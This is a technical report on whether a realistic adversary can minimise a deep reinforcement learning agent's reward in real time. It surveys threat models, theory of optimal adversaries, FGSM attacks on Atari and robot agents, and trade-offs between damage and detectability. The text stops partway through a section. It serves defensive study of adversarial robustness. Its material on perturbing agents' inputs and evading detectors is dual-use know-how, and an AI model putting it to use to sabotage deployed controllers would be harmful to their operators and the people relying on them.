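# Can a realistic adversary reliably minimise the reward of a deep reinforcement learning agent in real time?

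## The agent, the adversary and the conditions of a realistic attack

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions. The network receives a description of its surroundings, outputs an action and collects a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the network's weights to increase this reward. Researchers have used the method to produce programs that play Go and video games, control robots and steer simulated cars. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the network's behaviour then depends on its sensor input.

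Small, deliberate changes to a deep reinforcement learning agent's input can make it act badly, even if it is well trained. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) traces the early demonstrations to 2017. It is less clear how much harm such changes can do outside the laboratory. An experimenter can pause or rewind a simulated game, or edit the agent's memory, but someone trying to sabotage a moving robot mostly can't do these things. This report examines how low an adversary working under realistic limits can push an agent's reward, and how reliably.

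### The trained agent, with Pong as the example

Pong is a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent moves the right paddle, using six joystick actions, against a computer-controlled left paddle. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the computer's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own. The *reward* at each step is the change in that score, so it is +1, −1 or (nearly always) 0. An *episode* is one match, which ends when either side reaches 21 points, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in the episode. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns the agent's input into an action or a probability for each action, and here it is a neural network. The agent under attack is called the *victim*, and whoever tries to lower its return is the *adversary*.

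Two further quantities matter because most attacks use them as a guide. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the reward the victim can expect to collect from state $s$ onward if it keeps following its policy. The *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the victim first takes action $a$ and only then goes back to its policy:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

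The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the ball twenty decisions away from the victim's paddle, a miss would contribute about −0.82 to the value. But moving the wrong way now hardly matters, because the paddle has time to move back, so all six actions have nearly the same $Q$. When the ball is two decisions away and the paddle is just short of it, one action saves the point and another loses it, so their $Q$ values are far apart. A wrong action therefore does not always lose the point. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues note in conference slides on their attack that one successful adversarial input might not affect the task at all.

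Victims store these functions in different ways. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates $Q$ for every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The algorithms PPO and A2C train a policy directly, alongside a "critic" that estimates $V$. Agents commonly learn by maximising the discounted sum, but researchers score them on the undiscounted sum, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains. An adversary who tries to lower $Q$ or $V$ at each step is therefore targeting a proxy for the undiscounted sum.

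### Why the older frames are out of reach

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving the network the last four frames together, and later Atari agents mostly do the same. Each raw frame is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. Preprocessing turns it grey and shrinks it to 84 by 84, and the agent stacks four of these:

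$$s_t=\{f(o_{t-3}),\,f(o_{t-2}),\,f(o_{t-1}),\,f(o_t)\}.$$

Each $o$ is an *observation* (one frame), and $f$ is the preprocessing. The stack $s_t$ is the *state*, the full input to the policy, and contains 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers.

When the newest frame $o_t$ arrives, the victim already has the other three in memory. An attack that computes a change to the complete state can begin only once the fourth frame is in, and carrying it out means rewriting the three stored frames. An adversary who can't write to the victim's memory can alter each frame only before the victim stores it. Altering every frame this way fills the whole stack with altered frames after four steps, but the adversary has to choose each change without knowing what the later frames will look like.

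### The perturbation and its bound

The *perturbation* $r$ is what the adversary adds, so that the victim acts on $s+r$ in place of $s$. The game itself doesn't change. The ball is where it was, and the next frame follows from the action the victim really took. What makes the perturbation adversarial is the way the adversary chooses it: in the formulation that Schott and colleagues give, the adversary looks for the altered input that changes the network's output most while staying within a budget. Most of the work on this question sets the budget with the L-infinity norm,

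$$\|r\|_\infty=\max_i|r_i|\le\varepsilon,$$

so that no single input value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.01 lets each pixel shift by about two and a half of the usual 255 grey levels, which a person would have trouble seeing. The norm puts no limit on how many pixels shift, though. All 28,224 may move at once, and usually most of them do.

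Values of $\varepsilon$ can't be compared directly across tasks. A walking robot's input consists of joint angles and velocities, while Pong's consists of pixel brightnesses, so a bound of 0.2 on the robot is not meaningfully twenty times as strong as a bound of 0.01 on Pong.

### What a realistic adversary may do

This report judges the rest of the evidence largely by the conditions in Tekgul and Marchal (2021), *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their adversary succeeds if the attack "limits" the victim "to a low return", is fast enough to run while the victim is acting, and evades known detection methods. The return does not have to be the lowest possible.

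The adversary has *white-box* access, which means they have the weights of the victim's network ($Q$ for a DQN victim, the policy and $V$ for the others). They can also read the victim's memory. To prepare, they watch the victim play one complete episode, save every state, and copy the network onto their own machine.

The adversary can't reset the environment, return it to an earlier moment or delay it. They also can't alter the victim's inner workings, such as its stored frames or the rewards it receives. Tekgul and Marchal rule out changes to memory because anyone who could rewrite the victim's memory could wreck its performance directly, without clever perturbations. They also exclude crude tricks, such as swapping one frame for another, because these are easy to spot.

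The ban on resets is a stricter condition than it may seem, because the standard test software lets anyone return a game to an earlier state. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), the platform on which nearly all the Atari experiments run, has one command that saves the exact state of a game and another that restores it. An attacker can use them to try a perturbation, see what the victim does, then go back and try another, but has no comparable way to rewind a car on a road.

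Several of the conditions are still generous to the adversary. Knowing the weights is the obvious one. A company that deploys a controller need not publish its network, and later work drops the assumption. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, give their attacker no weights, no gradients and no chance to query the victim. All the attacker knows about the victim comes from twenty recorded episodes of normal, safe behaviour, though they may also practise in a copy of the task. (Their attacker wants to cause safety violations, which is a different aim from low reward.)

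Tekgul and Marchal make a less visible concession in an appendix, where they mention that they add the perturbation to frames that preprocessing has already shrunk and converted to greyscale. An attacker in front of a camera, or on the cable between the screen and the agent, would have to alter the full-size colour image, and the effect might not survive the shrinking. Altering the finished 84 by 84 image puts the adversary inside the victim's software, close to the memory that the rules forbid them to touch. This is in slight tension with the argument about memory, since somebody with that much access could perhaps do worse things than add noise.

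All of these adversaries can change what the victim receives at every step. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is unusually open about this assumption. It assumes the adversary can inject perturbations and leaves aside how anyone would gain that ability. It also separates an adversary who can both read and perturb observations from one who can only perturb them. The second is much weaker than the attacker in the Atari experiments, who has read everything.

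### The time budget

"Fast enough" has a definition. Between one observation and the next, the victim needs some time to run its network and carry out the action. Whatever is left over belongs to the adversary:

$$T_{\max}=\frac{1}{\text{frame rate}}-\text{response time}.$$

Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. Tekgul and Marchal computed a budget of 16.3 ms for a DQN victim playing Pong and 15.7 ms for PPO and A2C victims, which implies that the victims needed roughly 0.4 and 1 ms to respond. For two simulated walking robots the budget was 7.9 ms. The *online cost*, the computing the adversary does at each step during play, must fit within this budget. The *offline cost*, the computing done before the attack begins, is not subject to the budget and can take minutes or days. An attack whose online cost exceeds $T_{\max}$ must either stop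 the environment or leave some frames unaltered.

In these experiments the victim forms a new state at every fourth frame and repeats its action in between, so it makes about fifteen decisions a second rather than sixty, with 67 ms for each. An adversary who needs to intercept every frame before the victim stores it still has only about 17 ms per frame.

In other ways the formula is lenient. It gives the adversary all the time left in the interval and sets none aside for moving data in and out. On Pong, an attack that used all of that time would add a delay of about 16 ms to a victim that normally responds in under a millisecond. A monitoring system might well detect this, even though the game would carry on. The simulator doesn't enforce the deadline either. Bellemare and colleagues built it to run at up to 6,000 frames per second or to wait for the agent as long as necessary. When an attack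 on a simulated agent is said to work "in real time", this usually means that someone timed the attack and compared the result with $T_{\max}$.

The paper's time budget for one of the robots, the Humanoid, looks odd because the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page gives a default interval of 15 ms between actions, almost twice as long. The software versions may differ, or the experimenters may have used one setting for both robots. If the documented default applies, the adversary had more time than the paper allowed, and the paper's limit was stricter than necessary.

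### The benchmarks and their lowest scores

The central experiments repeatedly use three Atari games and two simulated robots. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across lanes of traffic and, according to the Farama Foundation's *Freeway* page, earns a point each time the chicken reaches the top of the screen. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The robots are simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Walker2d is a two-dimensional, two-legged figure whose policy sets the torque at six joints, and Humanoid is a three-dimensional body with seventeen.

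| Task | Numbers in one state | Time between observations | Range of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 28,224 | 16.7 ms | −21 to 21 |
| Freeway | 28,224 | 16.7 ms | 0 upward |
| Breakout | 28,224 | 16.7 ms | 0 upward |
| Walker2d | 17 | 8 ms | no fixed lowest value |
| Humanoid | 348 | 15 ms (documented default) | no fixed lowest value |

To force the lowest score in Pong, a 21–0 defeat, an adversary has to make the victim miss every ball. In Freeway it only has to keep the chicken from crossing. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page explains that in Breakout the ball doesn't appear until the player presses the fire button, at the start and again after each lost life, and until then the game stands still without ending. A victim that never pressed fire would therefore score zero without ever losing. According to the same page, the games are deterministic unless the software adds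 randomness, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves. This also helps an adversary, because a perturbation that worked in one episode will be applied to very similar frames in the next.

The robots' returns have no such floor. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, the robot receives 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for effort. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. A robot that falls straight away therefore has a return close to zero, while one that walked backward at 2 metres per second for the whole episode would lose about a point per step and finish near −1,000. For Humanoid, the bonus for staying upright is 5 points a step, and the robot would have to run backward at more than 4 metres per second before its reward turned negative (leaving the small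 penalties aside), so an early fall is probably about the worst outcome in practice.

### Three claims that often run together

When a paper reports that an attack "destroys" an agent's performance, it may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the attack lowers the agent's return, and comparing average returns with and without the attack is enough to establish it. If the attack changes a Pong agent's usual score from 21–0 to 21–16, the agent's winning margin falls by about three quarters, but it still wins every match.

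A stronger claim is that the attack drives the return to the lowest possible value. Making the agent lose isn't sufficient, since a 21–20 defeat in Pong gives a return of −1, twenty points above the minimum. The claim is easier to check in some tasks than in others. A score of zero in Freeway or −21 in Pong proves it for that episode, but a low score on Walker2d doesn't show whether a better attack would have gone lower.

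An average return can hide whether the attack minimises the agent's reward in nearly every episode, as claimed. Ten matches of Pong with a mean return of −12.6 might be eight 21–0 defeats and two 21–0 victories, or ten defeats by 12 or 13 points each. The difference matters a great deal to anyone relying on the attack or defending against it. Telling the two cases apart requires the results of individual episodes, or at least the number of losses alongside the average.

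"Lowest possible" can mean the lowest score that the rules of the game allow, or the lowest that any adversary could reach without exceeding $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the adversary can do nothing, so the lowest reachable return is whatever the victim earns when left alone. Raising the bound can only lower this return or leave it unchanged. For a particular victim, it may reach −21 at a bound of 0.01, only at a much larger bound, or not at all.

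## What theory says about the worst possible attack

For a fixed victim and perturbation bound, there is a lowest return that an adversary can reach, and it can be calculated for small problems. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual framework, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*.

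An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The next state $s'$ depends only on the current state $s$ and action $a$, and occurs with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. The state-adversarial version adds, for every state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of inputs that the adversary may show the victim in place of $s$. Under the L-infinity bound, $B(s)$ contains every input whose values all lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks one of these inputs. The victim draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, while the game continues from the true state $s$.

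### The attack as a decision problem

Because the victim's policy is fixed, the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment. At each step the adversary sees $s$ and chooses an input $\hat s$ from $B(s)$. The victim responds to $\hat s$, and the game moves to $s'$ with probability

$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

Whenever the victim receives a reward $r$, the adversary receives $-r$. This is again an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the "actions" are the inputs the adversary can show. Such processes have an optimal policy under mild conditions, so an optimal adversary exists, and it never needs to randomise. (To keep the adversary inside $B(s)$, the proof attaches a penalty to every forbidden input that no later gain could make up for.)

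Write $\tilde V(s)$ for the discounted reward the victim can expect from $s$ onward under the optimal adversary. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big].$$

For each input they could show, the adversary works out how the victim would act, what that would earn immediately, and what the victim could still earn later under continued attack. They then show the input with the lowest total. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation to any initial guess converges to the solution. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ about 460 sweeps are enough to make it a hundred times smaller.

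Even an optimal adversary may do no damage. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the victim earns 1 each time it leaves state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3. The best policy is worth 100 from any state at a discount of 0.99. An adversary that can pass off any state as any other shows this victim state 2 whenever it is in state 1, so the victim stays in state 1 forever and earns nothing. But a victim that chooses between moving and staying by coin toss is worth 50 with or without an adversary, because it ignores its input.

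An optimal adversary in this sense minimises the agent's expected reward, so it needn't be reliable. An attack that produces −21 in six Pong matches out of ten and +3 in the other four counts as stronger than one that produces −11 every time, because its average is −11.4.

The theorem's conditions also differ from those of a realistic attack. Its adversary picks a fresh $\hat s$ for the whole state at every step, including the stored frames. An adversary who can alter only the newest frame still faces a Markov decision process if the state includes the altered frames in the victim's memory, so they have an optimal strategy as well. But every stack they can produce belongs to $B(s)$, so they can't push the expected reward below $\tilde V$. Neither can an adversary who adds one precomputed perturbation to every frame. For realistic attacks, $\tilde V$ is therefore a lower bound on the expected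 reward, which may stay well above it.

### Why attacking step by step can miss the worst outcome

Take a task with two states, and suppose the bound is loose enough for the adversary to force either action. In state 1, action $a$ ends the episode with a reward of −1, while action $b$ pays nothing and leads to state 2. In state 2 the good action pays 2 and the bad one −10, and either ends the episode. Left alone, the victim takes $b$ and then the good action, for a return of 2. (Discounting is left out here.)

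Many attacks use the victim's own $Q$ as a guide and try to make it take the action with the lowest $Q$. In state 1, $Q(1,a)=-1$ and $Q(1,b)=2$, because $Q$ assumes that the victim will go on to choose well in state 2. An adversary who follows $Q$ therefore forces $a$, and the victim finishes with −1. The Bellman equation gives a different answer:

$$\tilde V(2)=\min(2,\,-10)=-10,\qquad \tilde V(1)=\min\big(-1,\ 0+\tilde V(2)\big)=-10.$$

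An adversary who plans ahead wants the victim to take $b$ in state 1. The victim would do that anyway, so the adversary saves its one perturbation for state 2. The step-by-step attack removes 3 points out of a possible 12 because it ends the episode before the victim can make the more damaging mistake.

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, describe $Q$-based attacks as equivalent to minimising the immediate reward. This is slightly unfair, because $Q$ does include future rewards, though only those the agent would earn if the attack stopped. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks "myopic". They sort the existing rule-of-thumb attacks into four types and prove that these can miss the strongest adversary.

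How much this matters probably depends on the task. In Pong, the agent loses one point for a missed ball and play restarts, so the adversary seldom has a worse outcome to wait for. Walker2d looks more like the two-state example. Making the robot walk backward for a long time would give a much lower return than toppling it at once, but the adversary would have to let the robot keep collecting its point per step for not falling.

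### A bound on the loss, and where it stops being useful

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage:

$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a perturbation moves one percentage point of probability from one action to another, the distance is 0.01. The formula is useful because it doesn't require simulating an attack, only knowing how far the victim's action probabilities can shift in the worst state.

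At a discount of 0.99, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 9,900, so $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward. But every value lies between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so no adversary can reduce it by more than 200 times that reward. The bound exceeds this limit, and so becomes uninformative, once the action probabilities can shift by about 1%. In Pong this happens at a shift of about 0.2%, where the bound reaches 42 points, the most a match can swing.

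The formula is nearly useless for a DQN victim. A DQN always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the distance is 1 if the perturbation changes that action and 0 if it doesn't. If a permitted perturbation can change the action in even one state, the bound is a hundred times larger than the largest possible loss.

The printed constant seems to be slightly too small, because the first term in the proof lacks a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Restoring the factor changes $\alpha$ to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 20,000 times the largest reward, but leaves the cut-off at 1%.

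The bound is loose partly because of the proof, but also because it has to hold for every environment, including those where small disturbances do great damage. For example, a victim might earn 1 per step for walking along a cliff edge, but −1 per step forever after a single slip. Undisturbed, it never slips and its value is 100. If an adversary can give it a 1% chance of slipping at each step, its value drops to about −0.5. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with a narrow bridge. In open ground, an agent can lose nearly all the information in its input and still recover, but on the bridge the same corruption makes crossing almost impossible. The bound takes into account the size of the shift, but not whether it happens on the bridge.

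### From small tables to deep networks

Nothing so far depends on the victim being a neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, attacked a victim whose policy was a plain table for a grid of squares, computed exactly. The adversary could misreport the victim's position by one square. That was enough to keep the victim from its goal and send it into traps over and over, for a reward that the authors give as minus infinity. (That must be the undiscounted sum. At their discount of 0.9 it couldn't fall below −10.)

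In that grid the perturbation hides something the victim needs to know, because the right move can differ between neighbouring squares. A faint pattern over a Pong frame leaves the ball plainly visible. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, study this second case, in which no permitted perturbation changes the best action. A policy then exists that is optimal both with and without an adversary, but gradient training may not find it. They prove only that training reaches a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help, and in their experiments ordinary training produced policies that scored well but were fragile. So if an adversary ruins a Pong agent with changes too small to see, the weakness is in the trained network rather than the game, though no theorem here establishes how weak a particular network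 is.

Calculating $\tilde V$ would settle the question, but the method requires visiting every state. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an adversary who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. Their result covers attacks on the victim's observations, actions and rewards and on the environment's true state, and they extend it to a class of environments with linear structure. However, the time is polynomial in the size of the environment's description, and therefore in the number of states. There are about $10^{67{,}970}$ possible stacks of four Pong frames. Most never occur in play, but around any one that does, a bound of 0.01 allows each pixel five grey levels, which gives the adversary about $10^{19{,}700}$ possible inputs. Sun and colleagues point out that the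 adversary's problem has as many states, and as many actions, as the victim has states, which makes learning the attack directly intractable for images.

Taking the minimum over $B(s)$ is difficult even for one state, because the adversary has to know which outputs the network can produce within the bound. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) notes that exact methods for this run into NP-completeness, which means no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve the problem in polynomial time. Practical attacks follow the network's gradient to a good perturbation but can't prove that it is the best one.

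Testing random perturbations can miss effective attacks. On a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, Wang and colleagues built an attack that exposed a weakness exhaustive random simulation had missed. They could also prove safety by combining limits on the network's output with a linear model of the cart and an allowance for the model's errors. If the conditions of the proof hold, no sequence of bounded perturbations, however long, can drive the system out of its permitted range. No experiment could support such a strong guarantee, but the proof applies to a small system with known or well-approximated dynamics, and it bounds the cart's position and speed rather than the victim's return.

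For larger victims, an adversary can only approximate the worst possible attack. The adversary can be a neural network trained on the negated reward. Because the resulting attack is approximate, the 2021 paper on learned adversaries puts "optimal" in quotation marks. Apart from sampling error, the victim's return under such an attack is an upper bound on the true minimum.

### What the ban on resets costs

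An adversary without a model of the environment can still learn the optimal attack by trial and error. According to McMahan and colleagues, it only needs to watch the interaction, remember the current state, observation, action and reward until the step ends, and run any standard learning algorithm. For episodic tasks, they describe the adversary attacking a new victim that follows the same policy each time, so the guarantee requires many episodes against identical victims.

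The conditions forbid resetting the victim's environment, but they allow an adversary to buy the same game, load a copy of the victim's network into it and practise for a week. An adversary who can do this makes all the failed attempts offline and arrives with a finished attack, so the ban on resets hinders them little, provided that their copy of the environment behaves like the original. A copy of an Atari game will, but a simulator of a physical robot is only an approximation, and an attack that is optimal in the simulator may not be optimal on the robot.

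An adversary who has only the live episode is much worse off. Suppose the two-state task has a second version, in which both actions in state 2 give a reward of 2. The victim's $Q$ values in state 1 are the same in both versions, so reading them doesn't reveal which version is running. (An adversary who already knew what state 2 looks like could feed that input to a copy of the network and find out.) If the adversary forces $a$, the episode ends at −1, and in the original version they miss the chance to inflict −10 without ever learning of it. If they allow $b$ and the second version is running, the victim gets 2 when it could have been held to −1. The best they can do against both possibilities is to choose at random, allowing $b$ with probability 3/4, which keeps the expected shortfall at 2.25 points in either version. If they could reset the episode, they could try both actions and find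 out which version was running.

Real tasks are less extreme than this. A match of Pong has at least 21 similar rallies, so an adversary who fails in the first few can use what they learned in the rest, although each failure moves the final score away from −21. A walking robot gives the adversary less opportunity to learn this way, because the first fall ends the episode.

### Attack decisions that cannot be revised

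Some adversaries also want to interfere rarely, because each altered input adds to the risk of discovery. They must decide immediately whether to use one of their few attacks on the current input. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose et al., 2021) treats this as a version of the secretary problem, a classic puzzle in which an employer sees candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. In the paper's version, $n$ inputs arrive one at a time and the adversary may attack $k$ of them. Each input has a value, roughly how badly the attack would hurt the target, and the adversary wants the largest total value from the inputs it attacks.

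The Virtual+ algorithm first observes some of the inputs without attacking and records the $k$ highest values. It then attacks any later input whose value beats the lowest on the list, updating the list as it goes, until it has used its $k$ attacks. Its *competitive ratio* is the expected total value of the inputs it attacks, divided by the total that an adversary who knew the whole sequence in advance would collect. For one attack, the best possible ratio is $1/e$, about 0.37. For two, three and four attacks, Virtual+ guarantees at least 0.427, 0.457 and 0.477. With two attacks, the guarantee is highest when the adversary observes about the first 38% of the inputs without attacking.

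An adversary without the target's weights can only estimate the values, for example by using a similar network. If each input truly among the top $k$ is also among the top $k$ estimates with probability at least $q$, then the ratio is at least $q$ times what it would be with the true values.

In experiments, Virtual+ did far better than its guarantee. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the adversary could attack 1,000 images and had no access to the target classifier. A simple one-step attack fooled the classifier 59.2% of the time when the images were chosen at random, 85.2% when Virtual+ chose them, and 86.5% when they were chosen with full knowledge of the target.

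These results all concern classifiers, and two of their assumptions fail for an agent. The theorems need inputs to arrive in random order, but a game's frames arrive in the order the game produces them. The theorems also need the value of each attack to be fixed in advance. When an attack makes a Pong agent miss, the next frames show a rally that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so each attack changes the value of the remaining ones. The guarantees therefore don't carry over to agents. Choosing when to attack is if anything harder, because a poor choice can use up an attack and also steer the game somewhere less useful to the adversary. According to the paper, earlier methods for timing attacks on sequences needed several passes through the data, which a live adversary doesn't get.

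### Damage against detectability

So far a small $\varepsilon$ has stood in for being hard to notice. Russo and Proutiere object that the size of a change is a poor measure of stealth, since it ignores how the environment normally behaves and what the victim's owner is checking. They study an adversary who intercepts the victim's *actions*. The victim orders one action, the environment receives another, and the victim sees the true result. Its owner can compare each new state with what the ordered action should have produced. The average evidence this yields per step is

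$$I=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\phi}(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot|s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $P$ gives the chances of each next state after the action the victim ordered, $P^\phi$ gives them with the adversary interfering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. If the owner accepts one false alarm in every $T$ steps on average, then for large $T$ even the best detector needs about $\ln(T)/I$ steps to notice the attack. With one false alarm in a million steps and $I=0.21$, that comes to 66 steps.

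The adversary can now look for the attack that gives the lowest return while keeping $I$ under a chosen limit, or for the least detectable attack that holds the victim to a given return. After some simplification, both problems become linear programs, which computers solve routinely when there are few states. An adversary who wants to stay hidden usually does better by randomising their choices, which is unnecessary if they care only about reward. In a simulated warehouse with uncertain demand, Russo and Proutiere compared their randomised attack with one that limited only the size of each change. When the two attacks did similar damage, the best detector took roughly three times as long to notice the randomised one.

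In another simulation, a controller kept a two-dimensional system close to zero while the adversary added random pushes. The more weight the adversary put on damage relative to stealth, the further the system strayed and the more evidence the adversary left. Above a certain weight, the system became unstable and no stealthy attack existed.

A deterministic environment makes it very hard to tamper with actions secretly. If each action has exactly one possible result, a single wrong result proves interference, and $I$ is infinite. Russo and Proutiere had to restrict the size-limited attack in the warehouse test to prevent this. By this measure, swapped actions would be easy to detect in an Atari game without added randomness.

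Their theorems don't cover changes to observations, which they leave to future work, and the result there might not be similar. A victim misled by an altered frame still carries out the action it chose, and the next frame shows the true consequences apart from a little noise, so comparing actions with results would reveal very little. The owner would have to look for the noise itself, or for a victim that has begun to play strangely. The calculation also requires the transition probabilities, or a learned estimate of them, and nobody has these in usable form for a game seen through 28,224 pixels. So for the attacks on deep networks in the following sections, "undetected" means only that particular detectors failed to raise an alarm.

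## Attacks computed during play, and the conditions they fail

The first attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents came from image recognition, where researchers already had methods for making a classifier mislabel a picture. These methods calculate a new perturbation for each input, so an adversary has to run them while the agent is acting. Most of them break the time limit, the ban on rewriting memory, or both.

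### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, finds a perturbation in a single step. It starts from a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives, for each input value, how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly. FGSM moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

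$$r=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s\,\ell(s)\big).$$

If the loss were a linear function of the input, with weights $w_i$, the FGSM perturbation would be the best one within the bound, and it would raise the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Changes too small to see can matter because their effects add up across the input. If all 28,224 values in a Pong state had weights of equal size, FGSM would shift the loss 168 times as far as random noise of the same strength typically does, because the effects of the noise mostly cancel out. A deep network isn't linear, but over such short distances it is often close enough for the attack to work.

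For a classifier, the loss compares the output with the correct label. A game frame has no correct label, so in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) treated the victim's highest-ranked action as the correct one. A tiny change in the input usually leaves a DQN's choice of action unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. They therefore turned the $Q$ values into probabilities to compute the attack, while the victim went on choosing actions as before. Maximising this loss pushes the victim off its highest-ranked action, regardless of which action it takes instead or how much reward it loses. The attack is therefore even more short-sighted than one that aims for the lowest $Q$.

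They tested the attack on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, with victims trained by DQN and by two algorithms that train a policy directly, TRPO and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different starting weights, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged each result over ten episodes. In many cases, changing each input value by at most 0.001 cut the return by half or more. DQN victims were the most fragile. They also tried limiting the total change across all input values instead. At the same nominal $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, this limit lets the adversary turn about 28 input values from black to white, and it did the most damage. In one Pong example, the attack added a fake ball below the real one.

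A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level in an 8-bit image. To show how faint the perturbation is, Huang and colleagues point out that the attacked frames become indistinguishable from the originals when converted to 8-bit images. An adversary therefore couldn't send such a frame down a cable as an 8-bit image, because rounding would erase the attack. The adversary would have to add the perturbation inside the victim's software.

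Halving the return falls far short of minimising it, but FGSM did reach the minimum at a bound of 0.01 when Tekgul and Marchal ran it against DQN victims. On Pong the return was −21 with a standard deviation of zero over ten episodes, so the victim lost every match 21–0, and on Freeway the victim's score fell from 34 to 0. Doubling the bound on Pong made the attack slightly weaker, with an average return of −19.9. A perfect adversary could never do worse with a looser bound, but FGSM can, because it always takes the largest step available and its linear approximation becomes less accurate as the step grows.

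### Fast enough, but too late for three of the four frames

Computing an FGSM perturbation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On a machine with a graphics processor, Tekgul and Marchal timed it on Pong at 1.3 ms for a DQN victim and 2.1 ms for PPO and A2C victims. These times are between 8% and 13% of the time budget.

FGSM instead fails the condition on memory access. It perturbs the complete state, so three quarters of the perturbation falls on stored frames, which the adversary may read but not alter. The 21–0 defeats above therefore show what an adversary can do with write access to the victim's memory.

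This objection doesn't seem to apply to the simulated robots. Tekgul and Marchal write that FGSM needs write access there too, but they also say that each robot's state is a single observation, so there are no older readings to rewrite. An adversary who intercepts the sensor data could compute the perturbation in about 0.3 ms, within the 7.9 ms available, and pass on the altered reading.

For victims that stack frames, *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) describes a way around the problem, which is to compute the gradient for the newest frame only and leave the stored frames unchanged.

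They used this version as a baseline for their own attack, which adds masks computed in advance to make a DQN agent imitate a better player. On Space Invaders, newest-frame FGSM forced the intended action about 75% of the time at best, and the victim's score never matched that of the player it was imitating. Forcing one particular action is harder than stopping the agent from taking its preferred one, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far this version could lower the return. But it shows that FGSM can be adapted to an adversary with read-only access.

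### Many gradient steps for every frame

Other attacks take many gradient steps per frame. The best known is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation of each input that changes the output. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel. The search also starts again with each new frame.

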